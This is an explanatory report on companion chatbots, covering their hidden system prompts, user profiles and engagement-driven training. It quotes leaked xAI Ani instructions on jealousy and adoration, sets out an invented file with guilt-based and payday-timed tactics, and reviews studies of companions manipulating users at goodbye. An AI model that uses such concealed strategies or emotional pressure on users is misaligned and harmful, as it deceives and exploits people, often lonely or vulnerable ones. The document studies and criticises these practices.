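# Must companion chatbots disclose their hidden goals, strategies and user profiles?

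## What is a companion chatbot, and what can it hide from its user?

A companion chatbot is an AI product that a company builds to sustain a personal relationship with its user across many conversations. It may play a friend, partner, mentor or story character, and it answers at any hour. Well-known English-language services include Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs one called Maoxiang. Unlike a general assistant such as ChatGPT, whose session closes after it answers a question, a companion keeps a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user (Rijo, *Explaining companion chatbot*, 2026). *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025), a report for the British research organisation the Autonomy Institute, adds that companions often have human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory.

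The user of a companion chatbot sees the conversation. The operator, the company that offers the chatbot and sets its instructions, can also see those instructions, notes about the user, and sometimes a plan for what the chatbot should do next. This material shapes what the chatbot writes. Whether the operator should have to show the user any of it is both an ethical and a legal question.

### Who uses companions, and how they earn money

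Muldoon and Mullally estimate from app-traffic data that English-language companion apps had more than 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users worldwide in October 2025. Anyone who used two apps counts twice in those totals.

Estimates of how many Americans use companion chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 10% used chatbots of any kind for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share who used them for companionship at 4%. Three months after the February survey, *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (Verasight, 2026) found that 35% of adults had tried a companion app. Much of that use was curiosity, since 10% of adults had used such an app exactly once and only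 8% called themselves frequent users. Between 4% and 8% of adults seem to use companions regularly. Teenagers use them far more. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which just over half of US teens used companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily.

Some people also come to see a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with the chatbot in their own words.

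Most operators offer some conversation for free and charge for more or better conversation. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, scanned 110 platforms and found paid tiers that unlock explicit content or unlimited chat, in-app currencies, and payments to people whose characters attract many messages. Maoxiang sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan (about $3.50), a virtual currency and paid chapters. Its iPhone version has taken more than $22 million in purchases since its launch in March 2024, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

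Small developers are more open about their methods. Noé Campo, who runs the site Seewa AI by himself from Paris, described his to reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Users get ten free messages a day and can then subscribe for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. They can design a character's looks for free, and are asked to pay only when they click "create". If a user hasn't replied for several days, an automated system sends an email that picks up the last conversation. Campo gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

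The time users spend matters to these businesses, but indirectly. Operators pay for the computing power behind every reply, so they lose money on a devoted user who never pays. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It still had about 12 million users, according to Huxiu, but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the consumer platform and certain other assets, and that the service would continue. An operator in this position has a strong reason to turn attachment into payment. Minh Luong, who built and later sold the platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the incentives all favour designs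 that keep people on the app longer. Luong's average user spent about 30 minutes a day there, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

### What the model receives and what the user sees

A modern companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that engineers have trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It writes a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment is a likely continuation of everything before it. The model itself usually retains nothing from one reply to the next. When the user sends a message, the operator's software gathers several pieces of text, passes them to the model, and displays only the reply. The user wrote one of those pieces and may never learn that the others exist.

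One piece of the hidden text describes the persona, the character that the chatbot plays, including its name, history, manner and wishes. This text may come from a stranger rather than the operator. Zhang and colleagues explain that users of Character.AI can create a character by specifying its name, personality and behavioural guidelines, and that other users can then talk to it.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to instruct the model. It can set a tone, forbid a subject or prescribe a sales pitch. Users usually do not see it, though there is no technical reason to hide it. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), an issue brief for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, quotes a system prompt that the AI company Anthropic has published for its assistant Claude. One line tells the model never to open a reply by praising the user's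 question.

Chatbots have short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the recent conversation, which the software resends with each new message until it grows too long. For long-term memory, the software stores notes outside the model and retrieves them when they seem relevant. In Berrick and Gray's example from Meta's assistant, a user who is offered an omelette replies that they are vegan, and the system saves this fact and takes it into account in later recipes.

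Notes like that one are the beginning of a user model, which is whatever the product has recorded or inferred about a particular user. It can consist of written notes, numerical scores or patterns inside the language model. The user mentioned being vegan and would hardly be surprised that the product recorded it, but inferences are harder to predict. Berrick and Gray mention a system that infers from a person's region that they have a low income, which the person never said and which may be false.

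Companion chatbots have unusually rich material to draw on. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for social or personal purposes, and 39% said they occasionally tell an AI things they would not tell other people (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). In its bankruptcy, Character.AI sought to sell the account information of an estimated 21 million users, including chat logs, location information and "risk scores" (Dupré, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, 2026). Users can reread their chat logs, but the risk scores are something the company worked out itself.

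### Mira, an invented example

Mira is a fictional companion chatbot. Before each conversation, its operator's software passes the file below, also fictional, to the model but never shows it to the user.

- (a) Mira is keeping a secret about her past for a later story.
- (b) When the user says goodbye, raise an unfinished topic.
- (c) The user is lonely since a divorce and responds to guilt.
- (d) Offer the paid voice feature on Friday evening, after payday.

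All four lines are hidden text in one file, but they differ in kind. Demanding that the operator publish all of them, or defending them all as trade secrets, would ignore those differences.

Line (a) is a character's fictional secret. Not knowing it is part of the experience the user wants, just as readers of a detective novel don't want to learn the murderer's name on the first page. Any false belief the secret creates is about a fictional woman. The line would look less innocent if the operator charged users to learn the secret, because the secret would then be a sales device as well as part of the plot.

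Line (b) is an operator's instruction that applies to every user. Mira seems to the user to have something left to say, and the operator gets a longer session. Such instructions don't necessarily work against users. An instruction to give a crisis service's number when someone mentions suicide would appear in the same place, and users wouldn't see it either.

Line (c) belongs to the user model. The user probably mentioned the divorce, but the remark about guilt is an inference from their reactions to earlier messages, and they may not know this about themselves. Line (c) contains no instruction, but the model can use it to carry out line (b)'s order to delay the goodbye, since it hints that reproach will work.

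Line (d) is a plan for a coming conversation that specifies the person, the product and the hour. The operator may openly advertise the voice feature and its price, but the user cannot see that the timing is based on a fact about their bank account. Plans can also be kind, such as a note to ask on Tuesday how the user's job interview went.

A concealed plan consists of goals, strategies or intended next steps that shape a chatbot's behaviour towards a user and that the user cannot see. The goodbye instruction in line (b) and the Friday offer in line (d) are both concealed plans, although the operator wrote the first for all users and the second concerns a single person. The guilt entry in line (c) does not count as one until some part of the product uses it.

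Products on the market do things similar to what several of these lines describe. Campo's "I miss you" email reopens an old topic with someone who has gone quiet, and the charge at the "create" button appears after the user has put effort into a character. These examples show that the individual practices exist, but not that any operator has combined them in a file like Mira's.

A chatbot may also have a hidden strategy that isn't written in any file. Suppose the operator deletes line (b), but Mira still raises unfinished topics at every goodbye. This could happen if the operator had trained the model further on conversations in which users stayed longer, making the habit part of the model itself. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, none of which can be read as "delay the goodbye". Even if the operator opened every document it holds, the user would not find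 the tendency, which would show only in the chatbot's behaviour over many conversations. The operator might not have noticed it either.

### What it would mean to be open about Mira

Demands for transparency about chatbots often run together several things that an operator could do.

Identity disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI. It is the simplest kind of openness, but it changes very little in Mira's case, because her user chose a companion app and very likely knows that Mira is software. The user can know that without knowing any of the four lines.

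In purpose disclosure, the operator tells users what it has set up the chatbot to achieve with them, and how. Mira's operator might write, "Mira tries to keep conversations going when you want to leave, and offers paid features when you are likely to have money." The same notice could serve every user, and it would cover lines (b) and (d) in general terms without mentioning anyone's divorce. It would not have to mention Mira's fictional past. How much users learn from a notice depends largely on its wording. "We personalise your experience" also states a purpose, but nobody could work out from it what happens on Friday evening.

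Access lets users read what the product holds about them, either on request or inside the app. It would show them line (c), with its remark about guilt, and the payday entry behind line (d). Because users see their own records, they could discover that an inference about them is wrong, which a general notice would not reveal. But a user who reads "responds to guilt" still has to guess what the operator does with that information. Access also doesn't help users who never suspect that a file exists, and it doesn't reveal a tendency that comes only from the model's training.

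An operator could therefore fully satisfy one of these demands and fail the others. Mira's operator could print "AI" beside every message while hiding the whole file, or hand over its notes on the divorce while disclosing nothing about the goodbyes. Which of the four lines must the operator tell the user about, and which must it let the user read?

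## How do companions come to hold goals, strategies and profiles that users do not see?

The four lines in Mira's file would have got there by different routes. Somebody at the company would have written the goodbye instruction before the user signed up. The remark about guilt could appear only after the software had processed enough of the user's messages to support a guess. Training could also make a chatbot delay goodbyes without any file. What an operator can show a user therefore depends on where in the product the hidden material is.

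### One message, step by step

Suppose Mira's user types "I should get to bed" on a Thursday night. Operators build their products differently, and few describe them fully, but a companion with a persona, instructions and long-term memory would handle the message roughly as follows.

The software first searches its notes about the user. It usually has more notes than it can send, so it has to choose. A common method converts the new message and each note into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning, and picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the message's. The message "I should get to bed" might bring up a note that the user sleeps badly. The software can also attach some notes to every conversation. An operator might do this with a general remark like line (c), about the divorce and guilt.

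Next the software joins everything into one long text. The persona and standing instructions, including line (a), Mira's secret, and line (b), the goodbye instruction, usually go at the top. The selected notes, the recent conversation and the new message follow. The software can also fill in current details. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, an undated online copy of the instructions for a companion made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has placeholders for the time of day, the character's clothes and whether music is playing.

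The model then continues this text. Some models write out their reasoning before the reply, and the operator can hide that reasoning from the user. For Mira, it might read, "User wants to leave. Raise something unfinished. Their sister was due to call." This would be the closest thing to a plan in plain words, and the software could delete it as soon as the reply is finished. Operators seldom say whether their companions reason like this.

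The user sees only the reply. With line (b) in the text, the reply could be "Sleep well! Oh, but you never told me what your sister said." If the model also uses line (c), the reply could be "Okay. I'll just sit here by myself, then."

After the reply, the software updates its records. It may have a language model reread the exchange and note what seems worth keeping, or it may adjust a score for how attached the user seems. Line (c) would have started at this step some weeks earlier, perhaps after the user apologised at length for leaving and then stayed another half hour. The payday in line (d) could have come from a passing remark about being short of money until Friday.

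### When the companion writes first

A timer can start the same process without any message from the user. On Friday evening, the operator's software could assemble Mira's text as usual, add an instruction to mention the voice feature, and send the resulting message to the user's phone. The model does nothing between messages, but to the user it would look as though Mira had been thinking of them.

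The automated "I miss you" emails from Noé Campo's companion site follow a strategy that users do not see. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the site assured users that whatever happens with their companion "stays between you", while Campo could open every exchange and uploaded photo.

Larger products send such messages too. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) used xAI's chatbot Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 through accounts representing teenagers. Grok's companions sent them push notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including romantic and sexual scenarios. Some also claimed to think about users who were away. The testers could see the notifications, but not the rule for when to send them.

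### Ani's instructions and her affection score

xAI added companions to Grok in July 2025. The best known is Ani, an animated young woman with blonde pigtails who flirts with the user by voice or text. A month later, xAI's own website was exposing the prompts behind Ani and several other Grok personas, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* revealed. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in that organisation's database of AI incidents, lists press coverage from August 18, 2025 onwards.

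*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, later verified the key lines against the website's source code. xAI had told Ani, "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION." It also told her to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous.

The fuller copy in *xAI Ani System Prompt* matches these lines and adds others. It describes Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend", in a codependent relationship with them, but also instructs her to talk as if the two had just met and she already "kind of" likes them. xAI had therefore specified her feelings before any conversation began, though inconsistently. The prompt also tells her to act on her feelings rather than state them, and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic because that "feels unnatural".

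Several parts of the prompt, including the one about love and jealousy, carry the heading "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED". The heading lets Ani answer a user who asks, so it is weaker than an order to keep the instructions secret. But a user would have to suspect that such instructions existed before asking, and then trust a character instructed to act in love to describe them accurately.

Ani's jealousy could be part of a story, like Mira's secret, or a way of keeping people in the app, like Mira's goodbye instruction. Siddiqui and colleagues interpret it as a way of hooking users. The published prompt does not mention session length, and some people may well want to play at having a jealous girlfriend. The evidence for their interpretation comes mostly from xAI's instructions to its other companions and from reporting on the company. xAI told one companion to "toss in a fun question or a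 random story" if the conversation stalled, and another to leave users "wanting more right now". Two people familiar with the company's meetings told the Post that Musk was championing a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

Users encountered Ani's jealousy, whatever xAI intended. *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (Conger, 2025), a New York Times article, describes a user named Carlos who told Ani that he was married and wanted their conversations to stop being intimate. Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy; "She just went berserk on me," he said. Carlos tried to reason with her, although her outburst closely followed a rule that xAI had written for every user.

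Ani also scores users, who advance through levels of conversation and unlock more explicit content, including lingerie. Common Sense Media found that users raised their relationship level by spending time talking to Ani and doing things it "likes", and that unbroken "streaks" of use unlocked clothing.

Ani's exact scoring rules are not well established. Conger relies on online guides for the claim that users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. One such fan guide, anigrok-info.pages.dev, lists 5 to 10 points for light flirting and 1 to 3 for personal stories, with deductions for harsh commands and repetition. It also describes a heart gauge that appears on the screen as affection rises. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, from a software vendor, gives a total range of −10 to +15, divided into five levels. The two guides are hard to reconcile, because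 a single kind of message can earn up to 15 points in the first, enough to take a user from zero to the maximum in the second.

The published prompt contains no scoring rule, so another part of the product probably keeps the score. It is also unclear how the score changes Ani's behaviour, but the prompt page contains a possible clue. The English text calls for a happy voice, "intrigued and interested in the user". The Chinese version below it calls for a soft, relaxed voice and adds that the user is beginning to notice her. The software may change this line as a relationship develops, or the two versions may differ because they were copied at different times.

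Ani's users could thus see roughly what their score was and what it would unlock, but they had to work out for themselves how to earn points. The app did not show them the instructions about adoration and jealousy, which became public only because the website exposed them.

### Goals that no prompt states

xAI wrote its wishes down. An operator can also get a chatbot to hold on to users without writing any such instruction, by rewarding it for replies that people answer. Chai Research, a company whose app offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, described an early version in public. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to know which replies users found engaging, but paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies was slow and expensive. They let the users' behaviour supply the answer. In the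 simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.

From records of this kind they trained a reward model, a second and much smaller program that estimates how likely the user is to continue after a given reply. In the live app, the chatbot then drafted four replies to each message. The reward model scored all four and the software sent the one with the highest score:

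chosen reply = the candidate *r* with the largest P(user continues | *r*, conversation so far)

Applied to Mira's user, who has just announced that it is bedtime, the scores might look like this. The replies and numbers are invented.

| Candidate reply | Estimated chance that the user writes again |
|---|---|
| Sleep well! | 15% |
| Good night. Talk tomorrow? | 30% |
| Before you go, what did your sister say? | 65% |
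| Already? I was about to tell you something. | 70% |

The software sends the last reply. The preference for delaying the goodbye lies entirely in the scoring program. Nobody wrote an instruction to delay it, and the chatbot that drafted the four replies may have no particular tendency to do so.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method by giving some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. With 12 million training examples, conversations became 51% longer, and the best version made them about 70% longer. The paper is unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But conversations grew longer in every test of a reward model trained on whether users continued.

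One experiment followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with having none. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. It made conversations 24% longer and raised the share of users still active on day thirty by 12%. The second predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking the chatbot to write another. It made conversations only 4% longer but raised that share by 25%. The third combined the two goals and raised it by 30%. The choice of what to reward therefore matters a good deal, and an operator that wants customers to come back need not reward the chatbot simply for keeping them talking.

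Chai's reward model chose among replies but did not change the chatbot. The next step is to train the chatbot on the replies that score well, so that it writes such replies itself. Meta has done this at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper openly states the goal of improving "user engagement breadth and depth".

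Nie and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement. Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and competing replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. The researchers trained a preference model to score the replies annotators chose above those they rejected. They also trained programs to predict what real users would do, such as react with a heart or a thumbs-down, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Only the predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and Meta used these to help select training examples for the next version of the chatbot.

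In week-long comparisons with real users between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions beat the version they were tested against. The best raised engagement depth by 19.4% and breadth by 8.8%. These gains alone do not show that the characters became more manipulative. During the same development, the rate at which they followed their instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and users may prefer a character that stays in character. But the paper does establish that one of the world's largest operators selected training material partly by whether users would keep chatting.

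Chinese developers describe similar methods. *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* (2026) describes how MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, trains its newest model on signals such as how long users stay and when they ask for a different reply. MiniMax treats session length as a good indicator of user satisfaction. In its own tests, it also checks whether a reply contains "hooks" that invite an answer.

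MiniMax's account also shows how a model can learn planned behavior during training. To produce practice conversations, MiniMax has language models play both the character and the user, while a planning module steers the direction and emotional tone. The company then trains its role-play model on these conversations, and the finished model can reproduce their patterns without a written plan. MiniMax describes the module only as part of making training data, not as something that runs during users' chats.

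Rewarding a chatbot for return visits can serve the user's interests as well as the operator's. Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, has a plausible reason to want people back, because someone who leaves after one conversation may get little help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how Ash's developers trained it. One program reads a completed conversation and estimates the probability that the user will return. The developers combine this estimate with signals related to the user's welfare, which are meant to limit how the chatbot may raise that probability. They also measure how many words users write per message, as a sign of how much they disclose. Users who find Ash easy to talk to would have no way of telling that it was partly trained to be so.

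Rewards of this kind can also favour behaviour that nobody at the company chose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had talked to chatbots at great length, some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A reward model trained on whether conversations continue could learn from that pattern to score romantic replies highly, and the chatbot would drift towards romance without being instructed to. This effect of training is conjecture. The romance may not have prolonged the conversations at all, since people who were already absorbed in them may have been more likely to turn romantic.

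### The notes that ChatGPT keeps

Companion operators rarely let outsiders examine the notes they keep about users. The most detailed evidence comes from ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under European law and donated them to research. The data from 65 of these users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

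ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. Dash and colleagues calculated this by searching the user message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", which they found in only 84 cases. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share may be a little lower, but users evidently had not asked ChatGPT to save most of the entries.

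The researchers found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Much of it was not very intimate, because the category covered anything about a person's wishes, intentions, feelings, beliefs or knowledge. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a desire or goal, and one example was only that a user had learned what a Gantt chart is. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. These could be very personal, such as one that read that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

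OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Yet 35% of participants had something about their health in memory. That percentage is approximate because an AI model labeled the data, and its labels for personal data agreed with those of the human checkers only 74% of the time.

The often-quoted finding that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said needs care because it is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written itself. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. In a test that came closer to measuring accuracy, Dash and colleagues had an AI model judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred,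 and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that the judging model did not see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said, such as the entry "User likes Nirvana" for a user who had asked for "bands like Nirvana."

By this standard, the first half of line (c) in Mira's file would be quite ordinary, since "lonely since a divorce" summarises things a user might well say. The examples that Dash and colleagues give for their psychological categories describe what people want, feel or know, whereas "responds to guilt" is a note on how to influence someone. A general assistant has little use for such a note, but a companion whose operator rewards long conversations might have more.

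ChatGPT's memory has also changed since these entries were made. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* explains that the original 2024 feature wrote individual notes during a conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads across many past chats and builds a picture of the user, and the version announced in June 2026 relies on this process much more heavily. This version revises its records as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026." Who asked for a particular entry matters less in such a system, because it is designed to gather information without a request.

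Users can open a page that summarises what ChatGPT has gathered, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. The page shows only highlights, and *ChatGPT Memory Upgrade* (2026), an independent guide to the feature, reports OpenAI's caution that the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT has put together.

A system can also record details that users never gave it. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison published parts of the profile that ChatGPT held on him, and Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduced them. Much of the profile was accurate and harmless, such as his home town and his fondness for pelicans. But it also included details he had never told ChatGPT: his average message length, the number of days he had been active that month, and a tally of his last 121 messages, 30 of which showed "good interaction quality" and 9 "bad".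 The profile did not include a definition of a good interaction or specify whom it was good for.

### Profiles that nobody writes down

All these records are words or numbers that a person could, in principle, read. A language model can also adapt to a user without any such record. As the model processes a conversation, its internal calculations pick up signs of the speaker's age, mood, education or confidence, because these affect which words are likely to come next. If a user has apologised six times in an evening, the model may respond to "I'm fine" differently than it would to someone who has been joking, even without a note that the user is anxious.

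Operators encourage models to infer what users want because it makes for better conversation. MiniMax wants its model to work out from context whether a user would like a romance to develop slowly or quickly, since users rarely say which they prefer. This is a judgement about the user, but it need not be stored in any file.

The difference matters when someone wants to inspect or correct a profile. Mira's operator could show the user the words "responds to guilt" and delete them on request. But if the old conversations remain, the model can pick up the same pattern when it next reads them, and the guilt-inducing replies may return. Deleting the conversations as well would remove the evidence about this user, but not a general habit, learned from many other people, of reproaching anyone who apologises a lot.

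Researchers can sometimes detect a trait that a model has inferred about a person by training a small program to recognise it in the model's internal numbers. This can give an estimate of the person's age, for example, but researchers have to choose each trait to look for, so the method does not produce a list of everything the model has inferred.

Reward model scores fall somewhere between a note and an internal pattern. The 70% in the bedtime example is an explicit number about one person at one moment. The software could save it for years or discard it as soon as it has chosen a reply.

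### What outsiders can establish

Nearly all the documentary evidence about these methods comes from companies that chose to describe them or, in xAI's case, from a website that exposed them. It is good evidence about particular products at particular dates. Ani's prompt may have changed many times since August 2025, and Meta's results are not evidence about rivals that publish none.

For other products, researchers have to infer goals from behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) does this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the goals that would best explain a series of observed choices. For example, someone who watched a shopper take the cheapest brand every week could infer that the shopper cares about price. The study applies the method to real conversations between companions and vulnerable users, and also examines whether a chatbot responds differently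 as the same person keeps talking to it.

Such an analysis can reveal a consistent tendency but has trouble identifying its cause. Mira's behaviour at bedtime would look much the same in a transcript whether it came from line (b), a reward model like Chai's, or a talkative persona. Reading the operator's documents would not be enough either. *When Chatbots Accommodate* points out that platforms rarely disclose what they reward in training, and that such information often fails to predict how a chatbot behaves once it is in use.

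Much of the rest is unknown because operators do not publish it. The Ash paper does not name the base model or give the size of the version that users talk to. The only public accounts of xAI's rules for Ani's score are fan guides' reconstructions, which contradict each other. None of these sources documents an operator keeping a note like "responds to guilt" or timing an offer to a user's payday, but an operator that did either would have little reason to disclose it.

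## Do concealed strategies change what users believe and do?

Experiments suggest that chatbot replies shaped by hidden instructions and profiles can influence users. A single sentence from a chatbot can keep people in a conversation they have just tried to end, and an assistant with a hidden goal can often steer people towards a worse choice. But eight weeks of covert AI persuasion changed political views little. Hardly any of this research follows people who have been attached to a companion for months, so the effect of these methods within a long relationship is largely untested.

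### Dark patterns on a screen and in a conversation

A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests by deception, pressure or manipulation. Designers first used the term for websites. A typical example is a cookie banner that lets visitors accept all cookies with one click but makes them go through several menus to refuse. Visitors generally see the same banner, so a regulator can take a screenshot and count the clicks.

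Steering in a conversation is harder to document because the model writes each reply afresh, and the pressure may lie in wording that only one user sees. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, trace such wording to the training data, the operator's system prompt, later training, the user's own messages and the design of the screen. Manners also play a part in conversation, since many people feel they owe an answer to someone who has just asked them a question, though they close web pages without a thought. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for the deceptive designs that human-like products make possible.

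In a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other products, and kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots. These fall into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users about facts, weakening their control over how long they stay, faking a social or emotional connection, and pushing them to spend money.

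The groups do not separate hidden patterns from visible ones. Users can see Replika's daily login reward and its banners for the paid version. Other patterns depend on the user not knowing something. An operator may say it collects data to improve the service but also use it to build profiles. A chatbot may promise to keep a secret that the company's staff can read. Meta's assistant replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul" when Joshi and colleagues asked whether it would tell anyone.

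Two of the hidden patterns closely match Mira's file. One is emotional manipulation through "hyper-personalization", in which the chatbot uses whatever has worked on the user before. The note "responds to guilt" in line (c) would make that possible. The other is targeting users when they are vulnerable, for example by showing them an advertisement when their self-esteem is low. Mira's payday offer in line (d) is a milder version, since it is timed for when the user has money.

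The taxonomy describes what chatbots could do. It gives no rates, and some entries have no known cases. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies targeting vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet observed a chatbot demanding payment to preserve a user's existing memories or features. They also point out that many dark patterns work on people who know they are talking to software.

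### What companions reply when users say goodbye

The best evidence about real companion apps concerns the situation line (b) in Mira's file was written for, when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether users say goodbye at all, rather than just closing the app. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in conversations with more messages, and appeared in over 50% of some of the longest ones, so an operator that responds to goodbyes is mostly dealing with its keenest users.

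The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user and exchange four messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting a new account or conversation each time. In the paper's abstract, they call these 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, since no human user was trying to leave.

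Two of the study's authors read the replies for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation.

Press reports and other papers give the overall rate as either 37% or 43%. The latest version of the study, from October 2025, gives 37.4%, the average of the five apps that used such tactics. Including Flourish, which used none, would lower it to 31%. The higher figure comes from an earlier version, and the phrase "nearly half" in the latest version's discussion is probably left over from it. The paper does not explain the change, but excluding Chai as well as Flourish gives an average of 43.4%, which may be the source of the higher figure.

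About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Less often, the companion hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or described itself physically holding the user back. In a few cases it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined several tactics. This happened after only four exchanges, so none of it depended on a long relationship.

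### Does the pressure work?

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on the language model GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared at once, but participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that staying would earn them extra pay.

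The table shows how long participants stayed and how many more messages they sent, on average. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which 1,137 other people only read a goodbye and its reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
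| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

The often-quoted rise of "up to 14 times" compares messages sent after the hook with those sent by the neutral group, whose members wrote hardly anything more. The hook produced between three and four extra messages and kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer. That is not much for one evening, but at one goodbye a day the extra time would add up to about eight hours a year if the effect never wore off, which nobody has tested.

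The comparison also somewhat overstates the hook's effect. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, whereas almost anyone who hears "I want to say one more thing" will ask what it is. An honest friend who really had something to add would also get a reply. The experiment shows that such sentences delay people, but it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary effect of leaving something unsaid.

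Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Those who received the hook stayed partly out of curiosity. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry participants sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The pattern for the hook was the same in a second experiment with 1,160 people. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. But the curiosity ratings accounted for only six or seven seconds of the extra time, so most of the hook's effect remains unexplained.

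Some participants may have kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were courteous about it. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

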